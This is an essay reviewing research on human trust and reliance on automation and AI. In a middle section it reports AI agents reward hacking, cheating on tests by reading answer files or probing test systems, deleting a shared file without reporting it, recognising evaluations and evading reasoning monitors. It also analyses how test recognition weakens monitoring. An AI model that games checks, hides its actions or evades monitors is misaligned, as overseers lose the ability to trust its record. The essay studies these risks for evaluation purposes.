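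The aircraft task also differs from real service in the feedback people get. Participants learned during practice how good they were at the task, but they had no practice with the advisers. In the ten main rounds, they could judge the advisers only by the description of the testing, and they had no reliable way to discover that a well-tested AI was wrong half the time. A soldier who used the same aid every day would eventually notice how often it was wrong.

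## How much can experience and failure tell a user?

A person who uses a machine every day can judge it by its results rather than by what others say about it. New users often expect a lot from automation, so one of the first things they learn is that it makes mistakes.

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with help from an automated aid. Students with little experience of the aid thought it trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err, for example because a shadow can look like a person.

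The explanation increased trust and reliance even when the aid was not reliable enough to justify them. It seems to have worked at least partly by reassuring people. An explanation ought to help people predict particular errors. For example, someone who knows that shadows cause the aid to make mistakes can look more carefully at pictures with shadows.

### Leaving a better forecaster

People may abandon a machine after seeing it err, even if it errs less than they do. In the first of five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They read real applicants' records and predicted how each applicant had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model also predicted these rankings from the same information.

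One group made 15 practice forecasts, another watched the model make 15, a third did both, and the fourth did neither. The first three groups learned the true rank after each forecast. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true rank.

People would have earned $1.78 on average by using the model's forecasts and $1.38 by using their own. But those who had seen the model's forecasts were far less likely to choose it than those who had not. Seeing their own mistakes did not discourage people from using their own forecasts in the same way. The results were similar when people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. They were also similar when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task in which their errors were nearly twice as large as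 the model's.

Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose it than those who had never seen it perform, although the difference could have been due to chance in one of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

It would be easy to conclude that seeing the errors gave people too low an opinion of the model. Their estimates in the first study suggest otherwise:

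| Share of forecasts within five percentiles | Expected by people with no practice | Expected by people who saw both | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's | 47% | 37% | 18% |
| The participant's own | 37% | 32% | 14% |

The actual shares of accurate forecasts can be worked out from the average pay, since each accurate forecast earned $1 out of a possible $10. Experience made people's estimates of the model's accuracy more realistic, though they were still twice the actual figure. On average, people also still rated the model above themselves. Yet in these studies, those who had seen the model perform mostly bet on the human.

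The confidence ratings are consistent with this. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. In Lee and Moray's equation, this preference would appear as a low value of B, the operator's leaning for or against automation. Participants also thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, which would be a reason to forgive a human error sooner. But participants received no feedback during the ten forecasts that counted, so they could not learn from their mistakes in those forecasts.

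People are more tolerant of a machine's errors if they can adjust its answers. In three studies, Dietvorst's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* found that people were considerably more likely to use an imperfect algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, even within very narrow limits. They also forecast better, because they stayed closer to the algorithm than they would have on their own.

### Does trust come back?

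Trust can recover after a malfunction if the machine then works well. Kraus (2019) found in *The more you know* that malfunctions in automated driving lowered trust only temporarily, and that trust returned as the car drove on without errors. Telling people about the system's limits beforehand could prevent the drop.

Trust is harder to repair after a bad start. When experimenters gave people a system that was right only half the time and then improved it to 100%, trust still declined. When the system started at 70%, trust rose as the system improved.

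People may also misjudge a program's record when they have watched it from the beginning. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had people review the work of a simulated program that drew boxes around objects in images. Its accuracy never changed, but participants thought it got worse. Those who redrew its boxes rated it as less accurate than those who only marked each answer right or wrong. In two further experiments, participants reviewed a program that sorted texts by topic and thought it improved, though its accuracy was also constant. The results may differ because correcting a plain error makes it more memorable, while choosing which words matter to a topic is closer to teaching the program one's own preferences.

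Apologies seem to restore trust only partly. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that repeatedly made mistakes and then offered an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of these fully restored its perceived trustworthiness, and denials were the least effective. The participants' reaction seems sensible, since an apology alone is no evidence that the next answer will be better. A program can print one whether or not anyone has fixed the fault.

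### What a record warrants

To judge whether people overreact to failure, we need to know how much a failure should change their minds. Suppose a user has no idea how often a machine succeeds and treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. By Bayes' rule, after s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

After 20 successes in 20 trials, the estimated chance of success is 21/22, or about 0.95. If the machine then fails once, the estimate drops to 21/23, or about 0.91, so a user who needs a 0.9 chance of success should carry on. If the machine fails the next trial too, the estimate drops to 21/24, or 0.875, and she should stop.

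If the machine had succeeded again instead of failing, the estimate would have risen only from 0.955 to 0.957. The failure moves the estimate about 21 times as far as a success would, and it takes 21 further successes to restore it. So when the record is good, failures should weigh more than successes and trust should recover slowly, and neither pattern alone is a sign of bias.

A large drop can be reasonable too, if the user thinks that a machine is either sound or broken. Suppose she is 80% sure that a pump is sound, and believes that a sound pump works 99% of the time and a faulty one 60%. She expects it to work with probability 0.91. After one failure, the chance that it is sound falls to 9%, and her expectation falls to 0.64. This reasoning suits a pump, because a broken pump usually stays broken. It suits a forecasting formula much less well, because a formula that is working properly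 still makes errors at a steady rate. Dietvorst's participants had seen 15 of the model's forecasts and should have been able to tell that it was not broken.

It is still unclear whether people generally give failures too much weight. In a study by Biswas and colleagues, participants changed their beliefs about an AI only half as much as Bayes' rule requires. The researchers asked them in advance what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one, then used the replies to work out how firmly each person held their initial belief and how much it should change. But they estimated a single rate of updating for right and wrong answers together, so the result does not show whether people changed their beliefs more after failures. It does suggest that people can be slow to change their stated beliefs. Dietvorst's participants differed mainly in their behavior. After seeing the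 model perform, they were less likely to choose it than their loss of confidence alone would explain.

When failures are rare, even a long clean record is weak evidence of reliability. A machine that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure. A clean record of 300 trials therefore puts the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. More generally, n trials without a failure put the rate below about 3/n at the same confidence level, so a user who can accept only one failure in a thousand needs about 3,000 such trials.

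Few people get much experience of anything dangerous. A controller who has directed 20 drone strikes without an accident can rule out only accident rates above about 14%, and she has probably had no accidents with crewed aircraft either. This may be one reason Macdonald and Schneider found no significant link between experience with drones and a preference for them.

### Two agents with the same record

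These calculations assume that future cases resemble past ones. An agent that knows when somebody is checking can break that assumption.

Suppose a shop owner counts the till every evening, and her cashier knows it. An honest cashier never steals. An opportunist steals only when nobody will count. To compare the two possibilities, the owner can use Bayes' rule in the form

odds after = odds before × P(result if honest) / P(result if opportunist).

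On evenings when the owner counts, the till is certain to balance whether or not the cashier is honest, so a balanced till doesn't change her odds that the cashier is honest. If she began by thinking the cashier was nine times as likely to be honest as not, the odds are still 9 to 1 after a thousand such evenings.

From the thousand evenings, she has learned that the till will balance when she counts it, but nothing about other evenings. To learn about those, she needs a situation in which an honest cashier and an opportunist would act differently. Costly signals between states are informative for the same reason. Suppose she pretends to be away but counts the money anyway, and an opportunist would steal on half of those evenings. One full till doubles the odds that the cashier is honest to 18 to 1, and five raise them to 288 to 1, so she learns more about the cashier's honesty from those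 five evenings than from the thousand.

The argument applies to any two dispositions that produce the same behaviour in the cases a user has seen and different behaviour elsewhere, even without bad intentions. An AI agent's behaviour can differ in this way depending on what it has seen other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% cheated if the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on a new problem with no teammates' work visible, 70% of the time compared with 32%.

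A user who had tested such an agent alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion from an accurate record. Vaid's results can be explained without assuming that the agents hid anything from the user.

### Cheating rates and what they leave open

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing results from its own tests of AI models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company ran each variant of a scenario five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

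OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so knowing who made a model helps somewhat in predicting how often it cheats. But models from the same company can differ widely. Two of Google's newer models cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs.

A bad score is easier to interpret than a good one. If an agent cheats in 62.8% of test runs, a user has little reason to expect it to behave better when nobody is checking. A cheating rate of 0.8% could come from an agent that hardly ever cheats or from one that usually recognises a test and behaves well during it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated.

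These signs make a good score weaker evidence, because an opportunist that recognised most of the 25 scenarios would have scored nearly as well as a well-meaning agent. They do not show that Astra is an opportunist. OpenAI saw them in its own tests, and a model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. Gray Swan also keeps its scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them, although an unfamiliar scenario can still look like a test.

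Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on small matters is a warning about larger ones. This is reasonable, but good behaviour on small matters is weaker evidence about large ones, because an opportunist has little to gain from cheating on a minor test and may lose its chance at something bigger if caught.

A record can also count cheating as success. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 hacking exercises. On average the models passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from the test's own files. A user who relied on the pass rate would have greatly overestimated the models' ability.

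Telling the models not to cheat, and warning them that cheating would count as failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more after being told not to, and some of the cheating moved from web searches to probing the test's own systems. Someone who tried only one wording would not have learned how much an agent's behavior depended on the wording.

Checks for cheating miss cases too. NIST, the American standards institute, warns that its figures count only detected cases, not any model's true rate of cheating. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls its results lower bounds for the same reason. Asking the model is a poor substitute for checking. When AISI asked models whether they had cheated, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

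### How far does monitoring help?

Defenders of testing can reply that no opportunist recognises every test. If developers vary their tests and monitor what agents do in real use, an opportunist must either behave well nearly all the time or eventually get caught. This is a good reply, and its strength depends on how often the agent misjudges the situation and how often it cheats.

The table shows the odds that an agent is well-meaning after 1,000 clean results, given starting odds of 9 to 1. We assume that a well-meaning agent never cheats, an opportunist cheats in any test it mistakes for real use, and monitors of real use catch 80% of cheating.

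| Source of the 1,000 clean results | Odds that the agent is well-meaning |
|---|---|
| Tests that an opportunist always recognises | 9 to 1 |
| Tests that it fails to recognise once in 1,000 times | About 24 to 1 |
| Tests that it fails to recognise once in 100 times | About 210,000 to 1 |
| Monitored real use, where it cheats in one task in 100 | About 28,000 to 1 |
| Monitored real use, where it cheats in one task in 10,000 | Just under 10 to 1 |

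A long record can be very informative even if an opportunist only occasionally misjudges a test. The record is far less informative if it misjudges one test in a thousand rather than one in a hundred, so a modest improvement in a model's ability to recognise tests can remove most of their value. The highest odds also hold only if the opportunist cheats as often as the table assumes, so they offer little protection against one that cheats less often.

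METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) states that monitors at leading AI companies caught more than 80% of attempts in artificial scenarios. The real rate could be lower, since a monitor is most likely to miss methods that nobody thought to include in the scenarios. Its misses may also be systematic. If an agent finds a method that the monitor cannot detect, it can use that method every time, and repeated checking will not expose it. OpenAI's system card reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than earlier models at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's concern that more capable models could find ways to cheat that are harder to detect and more harmful.

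User reports cover situations that no tester invented. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving, mostly by doing more than users had asked or otherwise going against users' wishes. An AI model sorted the reports and rated 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports or counted the tasks that went well, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. But testers can use them to find the kinds of situation in which agents go wrong, and then reproduce those situations.

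Monitoring and varied tests are therefore most effective against an agent that cheats often in small ways, and least effective against one that waits for a rare and valuable opportunity. A user may see thousands of good results before that opportunity arises, and catching the agent then may be too late to prevent the harm. Testers can try to stage the opportunity in advance, as the shop owner did by pretending to be away, but this works only as long as the agent mistakes the staged opportunity for a real one.

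## When is reliance warranted, and does stated trust predict it?

A user can learn from a long record how often a machine succeeds, but she has to decide whether to rely on it one answer at a time. More trust is not always better, because if the machine is right 80% of the time, trusting it more will help her with 80 answers in every hundred and hurt her with the other 20. Ideally, she would rely on the machine whenever it is more likely than she is to be right, and otherwise on herself.

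Researchers measure errors in reliance with two rates. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that users follow, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right advice they reject. Suppose two users each get advice on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the machine is right about 80 of them. Both users accept 80 answers, but one examines each answer and the other chooses which to accept at random.

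| | Careful user | Random user |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 76 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong advice followed | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 20% |
| Over-reliance rate | 20% | 80% |
| Final answers right | 92 | 68 |

The random user agrees with the machine as often as it is right, so she could look well calibrated. Yet she would have got 80 answers right by accepting all of its advice. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad does best by always following whichever is right more often, the machine or her own judgment.

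In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in which people made decisions with advice from an AI. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither measure shows whether people were right to agree or switch.

The over- and under-reliance rates can mislead too, because they include cases in which the advice changed nothing. A user who would have made the same mistake as the machine without its advice still counts as over-reliant. Ten of the 22 experiments therefore use a method that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, which includes only cases where the user initially disagreed with the AI. It measures how often users switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right, and how often they kept their own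 answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

Both methods judge a decision by its outcome, so they can count a sensible decision as over-reliance. If a machine is right 95% of the time and nothing about an answer suggests a mistake, following that answer is sensible even if it turns out to be wrong.

### The wrong rate or the wrong cases

Judging reliance by results can also produce contradictory advice. Suppose a machine is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and its user would get 70 right alone. She follows 82 of its right answers and nine of its ten wrong ones, so she gets 83 right. Her over-reliance rate (the share of wrong answers she follows) is 90%, and her under-reliance rate (the share of right answers she rejects) is only 9%, which suggests that she should rely on the machine less. But she would have got 90 right if she had always followed it.

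Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this contradiction in published research and proposed a measure that avoids it. They define a user's reliance as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. They then compare her with an ideal decision maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks one. The comparison uses four scores:

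- R₀ is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is higher.
- R is the ideal decision maker's score from choosing between them case by case.
- Rₘ is the ideal decision maker's score if she has to follow the AI exactly as often as the user does.
- B is the user's actual score.

The most that anyone can gain by combining the two sources is R − R₀. Guo and colleagues express the user's losses as shares of that amount:

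reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, 60 of them routine and 40 unusual. The AI is right on 90% of the routine questions but only 20% of the unusual ones, and the user is right whenever the AI is wrong. Always following the AI would give 54 + 8 = 62 right answers. Following it only on the routine questions would give 54 + 32 = 86, which is 24 more.

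The user follows the AI 70 times, in 50 routine cases and 20 unusual ones, and gets 66 right. Someone who followed it 70 times but chose the best cases would get 80 right. The user loses six correct answers by relying too often (a reliance loss of 25%) and 14 by relying in the wrong cases (a discrimination loss of 58%). A warning that made her trust the AI less could recover at most the first six. To recover the other 14, she has to learn which cases are unusual.

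How often a user relies on an AI sometimes has little effect on how many answers she gets right. If she and the AI were each right in half of their disagreements and she had no way to tell which was right in a given case, she would do equally well on average whether she followed the AI always, never or half the time.

Guo and colleagues applied the measure to three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Together they did better than either would have alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI too often, but that this explained little of the shortfall. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

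In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even an ideal decision maker who saw both answers would have gained almost nothing over using the AI's alone. Participants could have improved by following the AI more, but the task was poorly suited to testing whether people and an AI do better together than the AI alone.

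These results probably overstate discrimination loss. The cases in the experiments were nearly all different, so Guo and colleagues could not observe how often the AI was right in each kind of case. Their main calculation assumes the ideal decision maker could have predicted the observed results, so some of the errors it attributes to poor discrimination may have been unavoidable. They also tried a more cautious method that groups similar cases, and report that it supported their conclusions.

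### What a trust rating can predict

Researchers often add questionnaires to these measures of behaviour. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 also asked for people's impressions. Eight asked how confident people were in their decisions, five used a questionnaire on trust in automation, and four asked how much people trusted the system. The review does not show how many researchers rely on questionnaires alone, because it included only experiments that measured behaviour.

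People's ratings of their trust in a machine can predict how often they use it. In Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant, the gap between operators' trust and self-confidence helped predict how much work they left to the automation. NORC, an American survey organisation, reports a similar pattern among the public in its *AI Adoption Report* (2026). In November 2025, 80% of people who used AI every day in their private lives had some or a lot of trust in its information, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never used it.

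If we divide people into users and non-users, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.47 between using AI and having at least some trust in it, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. The link is substantial, but it doesn't show which comes first. NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other. People who find AI useful for other reasons may also come to trust it.

Predicting how often people rely on a machine is different from predicting how well they choose when to rely on it. The careful user and the random user both accepted 80 answers and could easily give the machine the same rating. A single rating of a system does not vary from case to case, so even if it perfectly predicted how often a user relied on the machine, it would not show whether they relied on the right answers. Raees and Papangelis similarly conclude that impressions such as trust and confidence do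 not necessarily show whether reliance is appropriate.

Ratings also depend heavily on the question. Half of NORC's respondents did not trust information from AI much or at all. YouGov (2026) found in February that 58% of Americans did not trust AI much or at all. In March, 76% told Quinnipiac University that they could trust AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever. Opinion need not have changed between these polls, because "only some of the time" is a reasonable description of how often to believe a program that makes mistakes, even though it sounds like distrust. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) warn in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that trust in AI "is not one thing" and varies with the system, the person and the context.

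Even a question that compares trust in the machine with trust in oneself has limits. In August 2026, the research and media company Charter surveyed 5,002 American office workers who used AI. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8% of executives and 34.8% of managers trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of workers without managerial roles. Lee and Moray's rule predicts that executives would hand over more decisions, but Charter did not measure whether they followed the AI's advice. The answers also don't show who was mistaken, since an AI may be better than some people at parts of their work.

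To detect over-reliance, researchers need to know which advice was wrong and what people did with it. A survey of opinions therefore can't establish that users of AI "show no signs of overreliance", as SurveyMonkey (2026) concluded from a survey of workers it ran with the broadcaster CNBC.

### Using a system without trusting it

People often use systems that they say they don't trust. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,397 American adults, 51% had used AI to research a topic by March 2026, up from 37% a year earlier. But only 21% thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, compared with 22% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University, 2025).

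Programmers show a similar pattern. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that use of AI tools rose while trust in their output fell, based on a survey of more than 49,000 developers. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 84% of these developers used the tools or planned to, while 46% distrusted their accuracy and 33% trusted it.

Kreps, George and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*, proposed a name for this gap and tried to measure it. In October 2022 they gave 1,008 Americans descriptions of AI in cars, armed drones, surgery, police surveillance and social media moderation, and asked how much they supported using the technology and how much they trusted it. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and found that support exceeded trust in all five areas. The difference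 ranged from 0.045 for social media to 0.059 for police surveillance.

"Paradox" seems too strong for this result. The gap between support and trust is only about a fifth of a point on the original five-point scale, and it was almost the same however precise or autonomous the technology was. Increasing precision from 85% to 99% raised both by similar amounts, 0.39 points for support and 0.37 for trust. For a car under human control with 85% precision, average support was about 3.27 and average trust about 3.10, both slightly above the neutral score of 3. A small, steady gap might mean only that people are readier to say they support something than that they trust it.

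Kreps and colleagues measured support rather than use. Someone can support AI in surgery without agreeing to an operation that uses it, so the experiment doesn't show that people use technology they distrust.

Kreps and colleagues suggested five reasons for the gap between trust and support: fear of missing out, a belief that the benefits outweigh the risks, the lack of an equally efficient alternative, hope that later versions will be safer, and openness about how the technology works. In a second experiment, all of these except openness helped explain why people disliked the idea of AI replacing human judgment in moderating social media. But they explained the fall in trust about as well as the fall in support, and a factor that lowers both equally can't explain why one is higher than the other. The researchers acknowledge that this experiment did not test the paradox directly.

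People can consistently distrust a tool and still use it when the expected benefits outweigh the risks. Suppose a programmer can check AI-written code in two minutes and saves ten minutes if it works. She gains eight minutes when the code is right and loses two when it is wrong, so it is worth trying whenever its chance of being right exceeds 2 / (8 + 2), or 20%. She can use the tool all day and truthfully say in a survey that she distrusts its accuracy. Because she checks everything, she hardly exposes herself to harm and has little need to trust the tool.

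This works only if her check catches the mistakes. ADTmag reports that developers complained of output that looked plausible and ran but still wasted their time. If each mistake she missed added an hour, she would lose 62 minutes when the code was wrong, and the code would have to be right more than 62/70 of the time, or about 89%, to save her time on average.

Time pressure, cost and orders can further widen the gap between stated trust and reliance by making it harder to work without the machine. A worker whose employer requires an AI tool may risk her job by refusing it, and the pathologists in Rosbach's experiment followed the AI more when they were short of time. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,700 decision-makers, commissioned by the software company SAS, in which nearly 90% said that AI agents played some part in their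 organisation's decisions, but only 66% trusted such agents. Some of them were presumably working with agents that other people had chosen.

When people have an easy alternative, low trust and low use are more likely to go together. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* found that 6% of people in Britain said they trusted answers from AI chatbots and 4% used them for news, according to Press Gazette. British readers can go to a newspaper or broadcaster instead, but an employee may have to use whatever system her company has bought.

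### What brings reliance closer to performance?

In Raees and Papangelis's review, seven studies found that the factor they tested made reliance more appropriate, five found that it made reliance less appropriate, and six found no clear effect. The helpful methods included second opinions, explanations in the form of a deductive argument, and cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an answer. The review does not compare the sizes of these effects. The harmful factors include difficult tasks and people's misjudgments of themselves, which are obstacles to appropriate reliance more than attempts to improve it.

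In the experiment on law school questions, explanations did not significantly improve people's scores overall. They raised scores when the AI was right and lowered them when it was wrong, reducing under-reliance but increasing over-reliance. The explanations seem to have made the AI more persuasive in general without helping people find its mistakes.

An explanation may work better if people can compare it with something they know, as the precise descriptions did in the puzzle studied by Poelitz and colleagues. Adding doubt whenever the puzzle AI's reported uncertainty was high made people reject many correct moves. They rejected so many that the added doubt would have improved their decisions only if the AI had been wrong on more than about 73% of its moves.

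Telling people how accurate an AI is can also help. Of the conditions that Lai and Tan compared, people judged hotel reviews best when they saw the AI's answer together with its overall accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that showing these two together led to less discrimination loss than highlighting the words that had influenced the AI. They suggest that the accuracy figure helped people to tell when the AI was better than they were. But the figure is the same for every review, so it is hard to see how it could do that. Perhaps it encouraged people to accept the AI's answer when they were unsure of their own.

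Training has had mixed results. The tutorial in He's experiment improved reliance among people who had overrated themselves. But when Li and colleagues taught people that an AI overstated its confidence, those people rejected more of its advice, including good advice. The cadets at West Point followed bad advice about half as often as the public, but nobody has shown that their training was the reason.

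In 2024 He, Bharos and Gadiraju tested whether having people look for an AI's faults before using it would prevent over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis list the result among the negative ones, under the heading of a poor impression. Correcting mistakes during use has a similar drawback. In the experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues, people who redrew the program's boxes trusted it less and thought it less accurate. It made no significant difference whether the researchers had led them to believe that the program was learning from their corrections.

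Users who learn only that a program makes mistakes, and not what causes them, can do little except rely on it less everywhere.

Another approach is to have people answer before they see the advice, so that it can't influence their first judgment. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with people who predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again. Those who answered first were about as accurate as those who saw the AI's prediction immediately. Guo and colleagues question whether similar accuracy means the two groups used the advice equally well, because the best score each group could have achieved was different.

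In 20 of the 22 experiments in the review, people answered before they saw the advice, at least in part. Researchers need this first answer to know whether the advice changed it. But many AI systems show their answer straight away, and their users may follow it more readily than people who have already committed to an answer. Nearly all of the experiments used people without expertise in the task or in AI, and seven used a simulated AI, so the results may not carry over to a doctor or an officer who uses the same system every day.

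Most of these methods take time and effort, and gains in accuracy do not show whether they are worthwhile. Suppose that answering first adds 30 seconds to each case and prevents three errors in every hundred. The user spends 50 extra minutes per hundred cases, or about 17 minutes for each error she avoids. Spending that long is worthwhile to prevent a missed tumour, but not a misfiled email.

People already seem to consider the stakes when deciding whether to rely on an AI. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people were less likely to over-rely on one when a mistake would matter more, such as sending an unprofessional email to a boss, than when they were judging the mood of a tweet. A compulsory pause may therefore add little where users already take care, and they may resent it where they don't think the answer matters.
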